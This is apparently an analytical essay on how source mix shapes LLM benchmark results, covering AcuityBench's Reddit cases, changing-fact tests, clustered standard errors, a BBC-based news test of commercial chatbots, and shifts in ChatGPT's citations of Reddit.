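The Reddit posts differ from the other cases in several ways, of which urgency is the easiest to examine. More than half of the Reddit cases belong to the two least urgent levels, compared with 19% of the HealthBench cases. GPT-5-mini exaggerated the urgency in 5.5% of all cases, the lowest rate of any model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 18.2% but recognised over 99% of the true emergencies. A source with many minor complaints therefore suits GPT-5-mini better than Gemini, which benefits when more of the cases are emergencies.

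The researchers also recalculated each model's accuracy with the four urgency levels weighted equally, keeping all the sources. The new ranking had a tau of 0.818 with the original, and models moved by up to three places. This reordered the models slightly more than removing HealthBench did. The urgency mix probably accounts for part of the Reddit effect too, but the paper does not give accuracy for each source within each level, so it is unclear how much. Comparing only the emergencies from Reddit and HealthBench would help, although Reddit has just 42.

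The writer's effect on accuracy is harder to separate from the topic's. The Reddit posts and the HealthBench conversations are both mostly in lay language, but mean accuracy on them differs by 18 points, so lay language alone can't explain the difficulty. Clinicians wrote both the Ramaswamy and Semigran cases, and mean accuracy on those differs by almost 13 points. Leaving out a source removes its writers, phrasing, topics and difficulty together. To test phrasing separately, someone would have to rewrite the same Reddit cases in clinical language and test the models again.

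The posts are also not a random sample of the forum. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) collected them for *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, using a language model to find posts about symptoms that had come on suddenly. They kept a post only if a verified clinician's reply had at least five upvotes or several clinicians agreed, which excludes everyone who got no answer. The posts average 228 tokens and come without health records, while the real messages they obtained from a US hospital average 511 tokens and include the patient's diagnoses and medications. Removing the Reddit cases therefore also removes many of the shortest descriptions.

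The physicians' ratings further narrowed the 362 Reddit posts in *AcuityBench* to 180, about half. The physicians disagreed too much about 133 posts and placed another 49 between two levels. They disagreed too much about only 61 of the 369 HealthBench cases. A test on everyday forum posts would include many more cases with no clear answer.

Every post from this source comes from one forum, so "Reddit" is too broad a name for it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) treated each of the 100 largest Reddit forums as a separate domain in *Paloma*, an early attempt to measure models source by source. They measured perplexity on 546 domains in all, including individual websites, academic fields and programming languages. They argued that a single average over one mix of text cannot show which kinds of text a model predicts well.

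Paloma also shows that a model's results on text from the same source can differ greatly between datasets. One model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one training collection and 391,171 on an overlapping set of papers from another. Magnusson and colleagues point out that such gaps can come from how the collectors processed the text rather than how it was originally written. Two benchmarks that both draw on r/AskDocs could likewise differ because one strips out formatting, edits the posts or selects them differently.

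### Facts that change in different sources

The urgency of a described symptom rarely changes from one year to the next, but many facts on the web do. How much these changes hurt a model's performance depends on where the facts come from. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a closed-book test called evolveQA. The test has 550 questions from Amazon's announcements about its cloud service AWS, 203 from Microsoft's updates about its cloud service Azure, and 169 from the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. One question asks how much data a storage device called Snowball Edge can hold for a certain kind of transfer.

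Each model's gold answers are based only on documents published before its stated cutoff, so an older model does not lose points for missing later news. The number of questions varies for the same reason, from 717 for an August 2023 cutoff to 922 for an August 2024 cutoff. The researchers also wrote control questions about unchanged facts from the same three sources. Like the unchanged functions in LibEvoBench, these help separate the effect of change from the general difficulty of a source.

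On the AWS and WHO questions, all twelve models did worse on changing facts than on stable ones, by 6 to 31 percentage points. On the Azure questions, the gap reached 27 points, but two small models did almost as well on changing facts as on stable ones.

| Points lost on changing facts | AWS | Azure | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25.8 | 20.3 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.9 | 8.9 | 31.3 |
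| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | −0.7 | 18.3 |

GPT-5-mini lost more accuracy than Claude 3 Haiku on AWS but less on WHO, so which model appears to cope better with change depends on which of these sources a test uses. A small loss can also reflect low accuracy on stable questions, as with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 17% of the stable Azure questions correctly. Despite its large losses, GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy on changing facts in all three sources.

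To find stable facts for the control questions, Nakshatri and colleagues left out the topics with the most conflicting information, so the controls also cover somewhat different subjects. Some of the gap may come from this difference in subjects rather than from the changes.

As in the test of Vietnam's provinces, models often gave the old answer even though they had learned the new one. When a model gave an outdated answer, Nakshatri and colleagues asked the question again as multiple choice. On average, the models then picked the current answer 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for WHO. Some of these will have been lucky guesses, but the change of format helped more for AWS and Azure than for WHO.

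### Communities with their own periods

Removing a source can also shift a benchmark's date range. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems on 1,730 questions from 13 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Annotators browsed posts from newest to oldest and kept those that needed reasoning about time and had either an accepted answer or more than ten votes. The paper warns that the posts "may over-represent recent time periods" and that questions about past centuries are less frequent.

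The paper's own counts show the opposite for the periods people asked about, with 806 questions about the time before 1900 and only 162 about 2020 or later. The warning makes more sense for the dates of the posts, since annotators who start with the newest posts will tend to collect recent ones.

The periods that questions cover also differ sharply by community. Questions from the four cryptocurrency communities are nearly all about the years after 2010, while those from the history of science and mathematics community are mostly about the time before 1900. The general history community supplies 801 of the 1,730 questions. If an evaluator removed it and the ranking changed, the cause could be the community's style of question or the loss of so many questions about earlier centuries. Comparing communities on questions about the same decade would separate the two, but that is impossible for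 periods in which one community has no questions, such as the nineteenth century for the Bitcoin community.

The ranking of systems also depends on how scores are averaged. The headline score in *TEMPO* weights each community equally, so each of the ten questions about the cryptocurrency Iota counts 80 times as much as each of the 801 about history. By this measure, the search system E5 ranks second with 30.4 points and SFR third with 30.0. Weighting every question equally leaves E5 at 30.4 but raises SFR to 31.4, ahead of E5.

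### Many questions from one page

Each Reddit case in *AcuityBench* comes from a different post, but many benchmarks write several questions from each web page. If a page was in a model's training data, the model will probably get most of the questions about it right; otherwise, it may miss most of them. The answers therefore partly repeat the same information, and the number of questions overstates the amount of evidence.

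*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts a remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. A standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew new questions of the same kind. The usual formula assumes that each question is an independent draw. Miller's version adds a term for every pair of questions from the same article. The term is positive if the model scored above its average on both questions or below it on both, and negative if it scored above on one and below on the other.

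If every article supplies the same number of questions, m, and answers about the same article have a correlation of ρ, the correction reduces to a single factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of questions = number of questions / design effect

Suppose a test has 200 questions from 40 articles, five from each, and the correlation within an article is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 questions carry as much information as about 91 independent ones. For a model that scores 80%, the ordinary standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. The clustered standard error is √2.2 times as large, or 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval widens from about 74–86% to 72–88%.

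Writing more questions about the same articles helps very little. Going from five to ten questions on each of the 40 articles doubles the total to 400 but raises the effective number only from 91 to 108. Writing five questions on each of 80 articles also gives 400, with an effective number of 182. At this correlation of 0.3, questions on 40 articles can never be worth more than 40 / 0.3, or about 133 independent questions.

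The correlation has to be measured because it varies greatly between tests. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

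Comparing two models on the same questions recovers some precision, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. If each model's overall score has a standard error of 2.8 points and their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. Treating the scores as unrelated would give 4.0. The same clustering correction applies to the differences.

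Wider confidence intervals do not always put a ranking in doubt. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, used 1,200 comparisons in groups of six, with each group sharing the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the four models kept the same order in all 10,000 resamples. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends giving a confidence interval for each model's rank, so readers can see whether a third-place model could plausibly be eighth. The calculations are old and simple, but evaluators had no standard software for them until recently, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a library for them.

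Neither the statistics of generalized accuracy nor a clustered standard error can correct a lopsided source mix. If all 40 articles come from one newspaper, clustering by website does not help, because with only one site the formula gives a standard error of practically zero. The five sources in *AcuityBench* are still too few to reliably estimate how much accuracy varies between sources, which is a good reason to publish each source's score separately.

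## A news test built from BBC articles

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots on questions about the day's news, all written from BBC articles. Because there is only one publisher, we can't leave out a source and rank the models again, as is possible with *AcuityBench*. But the BBC's separate services in several languages, and the chatbots' citations, which show some of the sites they relied on, help in judging how much the scores depend on the choice of the BBC.

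### How the test worked

The test ran for 14 days, from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day the researchers collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the Hindi stories are not translations of English ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each service, in the language of the articles. This produced 150 questions a day and 2,100 in all, and the six chatbots gave 12,600 answers.

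Each question asks for a detail such as a figure, a name, a place or the wording of a quotation. One asked when and where on VIP Road in Kanpur a Lamborghini crashed. The four wrong options imitate typical reading mistakes, such as a number close to the right one or a statement true of someone else. The correct option rotates from A to E in a fixed order, so a model gains nothing by favoring one letter. Each question also states the day's date.

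All six chatbots answered each day's questions at the same time, normally at about 3 p.m. in the region concerned. If one had run a day later, more websites would have covered the stories, and some figures, such as a death toll, might have changed. Each chatbot used its own company's search, whereas *The FACTS Leaderboard* gave every model the same search tool. The BBC test therefore compares whole products, and a high score may be due to the model, its search layer or both.

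### Accuracy with and without search

| Accuracy (%) | All six services | Hindi | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 88.0 | 94.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 82.0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 54.6 | 71.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash came first, leading Grok 4 by about 13 questions out of 2,100. Grok came third on the Hindi questions, behind both Gemini models. Without those questions, it would have finished just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

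Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, and a model may do better on questions in its own phrasing. Suzgun and colleagues had it work from BBC text, which limits how much of its own style enters a question. They also rotated the position of the correct answer and gave every chatbot the same questions, but these measures don't help much here because the same questions can still suit one model better than another. The researchers estimate that any remaining advantage is at most about one percentage point, but the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok is smaller than that. In a smaller experiment with misleading questions, they left Gemini 3 Flash out because it had written them. Having a second model write questions from the same articles would show whether the order at the top changes.

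The six models' stated cutoffs range from October 2023 to January 2025, so every article in the test is newer than all of them. The researchers switched off search for four of the chatbots on the US & Canada questions to see what the models could answer without it. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4 lost the most accuracy, going from 0.8 to 12.2 errors a day on 25 questions, and GPT-5 lost the least.

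The models scored 51–61% without reading any news, well above the 20% expected from random guessing. Some of this comes from ruling out implausible options and from knowing the background to a continuing story. Some questions also ask about old facts that appear in a new article. One asked which part of the Indian government houses the country's foreign intelligence service, and another asked how many viewers the 1990s television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged. Like the "History of India" article from 2017, such a question has a recent publication date but does not test recent knowledge. The 51–61% is therefore a better baseline than zero for judging how much search contributes to a score of 95%.

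### How the form of the question matters

Chatbot users do not normally get five options to choose from. To estimate how much the options helped, the researchers wrote another 150 questions on April 6, 2026 and asked each one with and without options. Three language models graded the answers given without options, accepting paraphrases and close rounding, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. Overall accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to 70–71% without.

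The chatbots ranked slightly differently in the two formats, according to the scores Suzgun, Shen and colleagues give on the project's web page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, although the paper reports that the ranking was identical.

| Accuracy on April 6 (%) | With options | Without options (highest of three graders) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97 | 86 | 11 |
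| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 93.3 | 76.7 | 16.6 |
| Grok 4 | 92.7 | 79.3 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 78.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.3 | 66.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3 | 47.3 | 22.0 |

The broad order held, but Claude dropped from second place to fourth, whichever grader's scores are used. This is another reversal of a near-tie, because with options Claude had led Grok and Gemini 3 Flash by only one question out of 150. Gemini 3 Pro's first place is less certain than it looks, because its scores cover only 100 of the 150 questions and leave out Hindi, its weakest language in the main test.

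The loss also varied by language. GPT-5 lost about 15 points overall and 32 points in Arabic, but there were only 25 Arabic questions, so the 32-point loss amounts to eight answers. Multiple choice may therefore make a chatbot's performance look more even across languages than it is.

Adding a false premise to the question changed the scores far more than removing the options did. Over four days, the researchers altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the US & Canada set and added a sixth option for rejecting the question. One altered question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died, but GPT-5 accepted the premise and gave the son's name.

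On ordinary questions from the same days, the four chatbots in this experiment scored between 88% and 96%. On the altered questions, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 46% and GPT-5 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing. Grok explicitly detected the false premise in only 59% of cases, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and 78% for Claude. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's higher score to its search, which often found the right facts even when the model had not detected the mistake. The experiment covers one language and one way of introducing mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users' mistakes would mislead these chatbots.

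### Why Hindi scores were lower

Average accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on questions from the other five services. All six chatbots did worst on Hindi, so a single weak model can't explain the gap. Even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% on Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

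The chatbots write fluent Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to search. When a chatbot is asked a question in Hindi, its search engine returns an English page on the same subject, and the chatbot answers from that page even if the Hindi article gives a different figure. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that 7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian, but English-language shipping sites put the share at 10–12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%.

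The best evidence for this explanation comes from switching off search in every language. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the Hindi questions correctly and about 58% of the English ones. Search added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. If the Hindi questions had been harder to read or guess, GPT-5 should also have scored lower on them without search.

The citations are weaker evidence. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to Hindi questions, but it had only 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the Hindi news site Aaj Tak. In answers to Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together had 5.4% of citations, and the leading Russian outlet, RBC, had 2.2%. Average accuracy on Russian was still 89.9%. Citing English pages does not lower accuracy if they contain the same facts as the local ones. That is more likely for an international story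 than for an accident in an Indian village.

English pages may also displace Hindi ones. Some events may have better coverage in English, the search engine may rank English pages higher, or the model may translate the question before searching. Suzgun and colleagues could not see inside the companies' search systems and do not choose between these causes. They also sent every question from servers in the United States, and search engines adapt results to the user's location. Repeating the test from India would show whether users there get more Hindi pages. Repeating it a week later would show whether the Hindi articles were missing from the search index or just slow to enter it.

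Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi has more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. The gap narrows but does not disappear when the researchers compare stories on the same topic, and Hindi still trails the other services on education stories. The researchers conclude that topic mix contributes less than language and indexing. They do not report how many points each accounts for. Recalculating the scores with the same topic weights for every service would show how much topic mix contributes.

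### When a different figure is an error

Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types, and the researchers used the majority verdict. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details, which the paper calls source divergence. Only 3.3% came from misreading a correct source. The chatbots therefore seldom went wrong once they had the right page, although the search wording and the choice of page depend partly on the chatbot's model. All three sorting models agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

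In some of the remaining errors, the chatbot had the right information but gave its final answer in a form that scored as wrong. This happened in 9.2% of cases. On the question about the intelligence service, GPT-5 explained that the service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but then submitted A.

Source divergence is a real error if the question identifies one fact and the chatbot reports another. BBC Arabic reported that Moroccan authorities had evacuated around 180,000 residents of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods. When asked for this number, GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which probably dated from earlier in the floods, but chose the option 10,000. Claude made a different mistake with the budget of a Canadian television series, which the BBC put at less than 5 million Canadian dollars (3.6 million US dollars) an episode. Claude found two sources with the Canadian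 figure but chose 3.6 million Canadian dollars.

In other cases the chatbot's answer counts as wrong only because it differs from the BBC's figure. The gold answer to the question about *Dawson's Creek* is six million viewers, because the BBC article said "about six million". Grok 4 took the average audience of each season from Wikipedia, calculated an overall average of 4.95 million and answered five million. This may well be more accurate than the gold answer, and Suzgun and colleagues themselves list the question among the doubtful ones.

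The question about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian has a similar problem, because it named neither a source nor a year. India's Directorate General of Shipping put the share at approximately 12% in its annual report for 2024–25. The industry's latest count, in BIMCO and International Chamber of Shipping's *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), includes 311,936 Indians among 2,565,580 seafarers, or 12.2%. The share was 6% in the 2021 count and 5.2% in 2015, according to News On AIR's *India becomes world’s second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026).

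The BBC's 7% is therefore closer to the older figures, unless it covers a narrower group, such as only people currently at sea. GPT-5's answer of 10% doesn't match the recent figures either. But 12%, the Indian government's figure, was also an option, and a chatbot that chose it would have been marked wrong.

Suzgun and colleagues point out that a chatbot can get credit without finding the BBC article, as long as it gets the right answer from some source. This is fair when sources agree, but when they disagree, the chatbot gets credit only if it happens to use one that agrees with the BBC. Adding "according to BBC Hindi" to the question would make the answer key correct, but the question would then test whether the chatbot can reach that one article.

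It is unclear how many of the 490 cases of source divergence are of this kind, but the published figures limit their possible effect. The 490 cases are 3.9% of all answers, so accepting them all as correct would raise average accuracy from 88.1% to 92.0%. Source divergence accounts for 38.5% of the roughly 434 wrong answers in Hindi. Accepting those answers would raise Hindi accuracy from 79.3% to about 87.3%, which is still below the uncorrected score of every other service. The same correction would raise Afrique, the next-lowest service, from 88.9% to about 93.3%, leaving a gap of six points instead of almost ten. Using the BBC as the standard could therefore explain a good part of the Hindi gap, but not all of it.

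Human graders can recognise that two sources disagree. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by European public broadcasters, professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in almost half of the answers and major inaccuracies in a fifth. These rates aren't comparable with the multiple-choice scores, because an answer with the right figure but a bad source could be marked as having a problem. Human grading avoids depending on a single article, but it takes far more expert time than using an answer key.

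### Access to BBC articles

The BBC tries to keep AI companies from using its articles, partly through robots.txt, a file that lists which of a website's pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not fetch. Obeying the file is voluntary. If a company obeys it, its chatbot will have fewer BBC articles to read, which matters in a test written entirely from them.

The chatbots cited the BBC at very different rates. Grok 4 linked to it in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9%, Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1% and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did. Suzgun and colleagues think these differences reflect compliance with the BBC's restrictions as much as search quality. According to Stanford HAI, Grok has no publicly known partnership with the BBC. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, a *Columbia Journalism Review* test of earlier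 chatbots, reported that the names of the crawlers behind Grok 2 and Grok 3 were not publicly known, so publishers could not block them by name.

The citations do not fully record what a chatbot read. The Gemini models often cite a Google redirect link that hides the address of the cited page, so their true BBC rates may be higher. Gemini 3 Pro gave no link in about 15% of its answers, although every chatbot was instructed to cite its sources.

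If a chatbot cannot open the article behind a question, it has to find the same detail elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues argue that this is usually possible, because three of the six chatbots cite the BBC in less than 1% of their answers "yet exceed 84% accuracy". But by their own figures, only Claude (90.4%) and GPT-5 (85.0%) exceed 84%, while the third, GPT-4o mini, scored 69.0%.

Scores above 84% also don't rule out harm from lack of access. Models without any search already got more than half of the English questions right, and Claude and GPT-5 might have scored higher with the BBC's articles. The three chatbots that cited the BBC more than occasionally took the top three places, and the three that hardly ever cited it took the bottom three. Stanford HAI says that companies that comply with the BBC's restrictions are "mechanically disadvantaged" on this test.

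The size of the disadvantage is unclear, because six chatbots that differ in many other ways are too few to isolate it. Gemini 3 Flash beat Grok while citing the BBC far less often. However, Grok cited the BBC only twice a day for Hindi, compared with about eight or nine times a day for each of the other five services, and its accuracy was about ten points lower on Hindi than on any other language. Reading the BBC may have helped Grok, but poor Hindi search in general would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would identify the questions whose answers appeared only on the BBC's site that day. If the chatbots without access did much worse than the others on those questions and about as well on the rest, access would be the likely cause.

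The scores are a fair guide for someone choosing a chatbot for questions about BBC stories. They would be misleading as evidence that Grok's model is more capable than Claude's, or that Grok's search engine ranks pages better, because part of the difference may come from whether each company follows the BBC's rules.

### The BBC's absence from ChatGPT

*Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), found a similar pattern a few months earlier. IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never cited the BBC, the most widely used news source in Britain. Perplexity cited it in 36% of its answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, cited it in 52.5%, but Google produced summaries for only 61 of the queries.

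The difference between Google's two products is the clearest sign that permissions matter. Google evidently had the BBC's articles in its search index, since AI Overviews relied on them heavily, yet Gemini never cited them. Search quality is therefore an unlikely reason for the difference. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, explains that at the time a publisher could withdraw from Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but would lose visibility in Search if it withdrew from AI Overviews. OpenAI directly confirmed the role of permissions in ChatGPT, telling City AM (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*) that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News that do not allow ChatGPT to use their content in its answers.

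Blocking a crawler does not always keep a site out of a chatbot's answers. The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler, but it was still the most cited news source on Perplexity. According to Tobitt, Perplexity said that it obeys robots.txt but works with outside companies that run their own crawlers. An evaluator therefore can't tell which chatbots have access to a site from its robots.txt file alone.

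Licences may also affect which sources are cited. *The Guardian*, which has an agreement with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. It was also the most common source in Gemini's answers, at 53%, so the agreement with OpenAI cannot be the only reason for its prominence. The think tank counted links and did not grade the answers, so its results do not show whether ChatGPT was less accurate without the BBC. Its sample was small, another AI model wrote the queries, and the think tank warns that the cited sources "can change overnight".

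Gemini never cited the BBC in this study, whereas Suzgun and colleagues found in February that it did so at rates of 4.1% and 6.9% of questions. The queries were different, and the February rates were low enough for that to matter. The later test also used a developer version of Gemini through Google's API, and that version may not follow the same rules as the consumer app.

### Alternatives to a single outlet

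Suzgun and colleagues had good reason to use only the BBC. Its local newsrooms work in many languages under the same editorial standards, so a gap between Hindi and Russian scores is less likely to come from the quality of the journalism than if the researchers had used a different newspaper for each language.

A comparison of chatbots, however, would be fairer if it used several publishers in each language, particularly if some have licensed their articles to AI companies and others block those companies. A test made entirely from *Guardian* articles could favour ChatGPT, just as the BBC test may favour Grok. Scoring each publisher's articles separately would show whether a chatbot's lead depends on one publisher's access rules.

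Another option is to keep only questions whose answers at least two independent outlets confirm. This would remove items such as the one about mariners and make the test less dependent on access to a particular site. But it would also remove many stories that only one local newsroom covered, which are the stories on which Hindi-speaking users are most likely to get a wrong answer.

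## The fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit

The BBC test recorded which sites six chatbots cited over two weeks in February 2026. The sites a single chatbot cites can also change within days. In August 2026, links to Reddit became rare in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI did not explain why.

The most quoted figures come from Promptwatch, a company that collects ChatGPT's answers from the ordinary user interface and counts the sites they link to. Its customers are businesses that want chatbots to mention them, so publishing dramatic charts helps promote its service. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, describes the company's public reports as content marketing but thinks they give credible hints about changes that OpenAI does not announce.

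### The August 2026 fall

Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of the links in ChatGPT's search answers from July 18 to August 7, but 0.52% from August 14 to 17, a relative fall of 86.4%. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, the share fell from just under 4% to about 2.5% on August 8, then to below 1% on August 14.

Reddit's citation share fell much less in Google's AI products than in ChatGPT, so whatever caused the drop mostly affected ChatGPT. According to Promptwatch figures in *ChatGPT citation sources changed* (Bernstein, 2026), Reddit's share fell from 2.22% to 1.54% in Google's AI Mode and from 2.37% to 2.10% in AI Overviews between the first and last weeks compared.

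One suspected cause is a change in how ChatGPT searches. Before answering, it writes its own search queries, which marketers call fan-out queries. Adding "site:" and a web address to a query restricts the search to that website. On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's queries that used "site:" jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%, and the average number of queries per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. Mohanadasan explains in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* how this could reduce citations of Reddit. A search of the whole web for the best running shoes may return a Reddit thread, but the same search restricted to runnersworld.com cannot.

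The timing of the restricted queries fits the first step of the fall better than the second. Search Engine Journal points out that the share of restricted queries stayed at 16–17% after August 8, while Reddit's larger drop came six days later. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Backing Away From Reddit as Reddit Tries to Become OpenAI?* overstates the change in reporting that ChatGPT no longer starts from the open web, because about five in six of its queries were still unrestricted.

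The operator can also lead ChatGPT to Reddit. Peec AI, another firm that analyses chatbots' searches, reported in July that GPT-5.6 used the operator in about 43% of its queries, compared with 0.004% for GPT-5.5. Brands owned 84% of the targeted sites, and Reddit made up 71% of the rest, or about 11% of all targets. If ChatGPT was still choosing Reddit that often in mid-August, restricted searches should have raised Reddit's share.

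The model itself may have changed too. On August 6, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, meant to make its answers more factually reliable and more focused. A model trained for those goals might cite fewer forum posts even when it sees the same search results. Willison looked for a new instruction against Reddit in ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and found none. OpenAI hides this prompt, so the search was not conclusive.

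Promptwatch raised the possibility of a fault in its data collection, and its co-founder Klaas Foppen advises readers in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* to "treat the size of the drop as provisional". A second tracker, Petra Labs, also found large falls of 81% for Reddit, 88% for YouTube and 72% for TikTok, according to Bernstein. This makes it less likely that a fault in Promptwatch's software alone explains the drop. Both trackers could still be wrong if ChatGPT had started to display its links in a form that neither could read properly.

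Petra Labs' figures also weaken explanations that involve only Reddit. Britton, a marketing writer, suggests that Reddit blocked AI companies' crawlers in its robots.txt file. But Willison (2024), in *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now*, noted that the file had disallowed all crawlers since about June 25, 2024, although Reddit appeared to show Google a different version. OpenAI has also had licensed access to Reddit's content since May 2024. A new block on OpenAI is possible, but it would not explain the losses at YouTube and TikTok.

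OpenAI has not confirmed any of these causes. It did not reply to Gizmodo's questions, and Something Inc.'s *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days* (2026) mentions only "a general denial".

ChatGPT may also read Reddit without linking to it. 97th Floor's *ChatGPT's Reddit Citations Just Fell 86%. Here's Why You Shouldn't Panic* (2026) describes a conversation that Mohanadasan traced through the browser's network traffic, in which dozens of Reddit threads reached the model but the answer cited none. Mohanadasan's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (2026) reports another case, in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit for posts up to ten years old, and six of the answer's eight citations were to Reddit. Two conversations are too few to establish how often either happens, but the second shows that ChatGPT had not stopped citing Reddit altogether.

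The fall lasted at least two weeks. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reported on August 28 that Reddit's share had stayed below 1%. It is unclear whether the share has since recovered. Later reports describe changes at other sites. In October, *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that government health, research and regulatory sites had risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explanatory sites had fallen. In November, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported citation falls of up to 90% for major publishers whose Google rankings had stayed stable.

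### The September 2025 fall

ChatGPT's citations of Reddit had also fallen sharply in September 2025 and, according to Mohanadasan, later recovered. Several companies measured that fall, and their figures for the period before it ranged from 1.8% to about 60%. All of these companies sell software or advice to businesses that want to appear more often in chatbots' answers.

Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) is based on weekly checks of more than 230,000 prompts. NP Digital's *Reddit's AI Visibility Drop-Off* (2025) uses 75,000 prompts. *Reddit stock is tumbling and ChatGPT may be to blame* (Khan, 2025) reports figures from Promptwatch. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports figures from Profound, which analysed over a billion citations across ten AI products.

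| Tracker | What the percentage counts | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | Answers citing Reddit | About 60% (early August) | About 10% (mid-September) | 83% |
| Promptwatch, in Khan | Answers citing Reddit | Over 14% (September peak) | 2.0% (September 30) | 86% |
| NP Digital | Answers citing Reddit | About 8% (early September) | Under 2% (after September 15) | Over 75% |
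| Profound, in Axios | Apparently all citations | 1.8% (June) | 1.2% (mid-September to mid-October) | 33% |

The first three trackers report very different rates of ChatGPT citing Reddit, but nearly the same relative fall. If one tracker's prompts lead to Reddit four times as often as another's, both before and after the change, the factor of four cancels out of the relative change. Relative changes are therefore easier to compare between trackers than levels, provided that each tracker keeps its prompts and counting rules the same.

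The much smaller fall that Profound found depends on its comparison with June, before Reddit's citations surged. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT referral traffic to websites drops by 52% in one month* reports that Profound's own research had found Reddit citations up 87% since July 23. If citations rise by 87% and then return to where they began, they fall by 47% from the peak but show no change from the level before the surge.

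The most discussed explanation in 2025 was a change to Google search. Around September 10, Google stopped supporting num=100, a setting that let software fetch 100 results at once. Many companies that sell search data had relied on it. Kevin Indig, an adviser to the software review site G2, suggested that OpenAI buys results from such companies and lost access to the lower-ranked pages, where Reddit threads often appear. According to Search Engine Journal, Indig called this likely but not certain.

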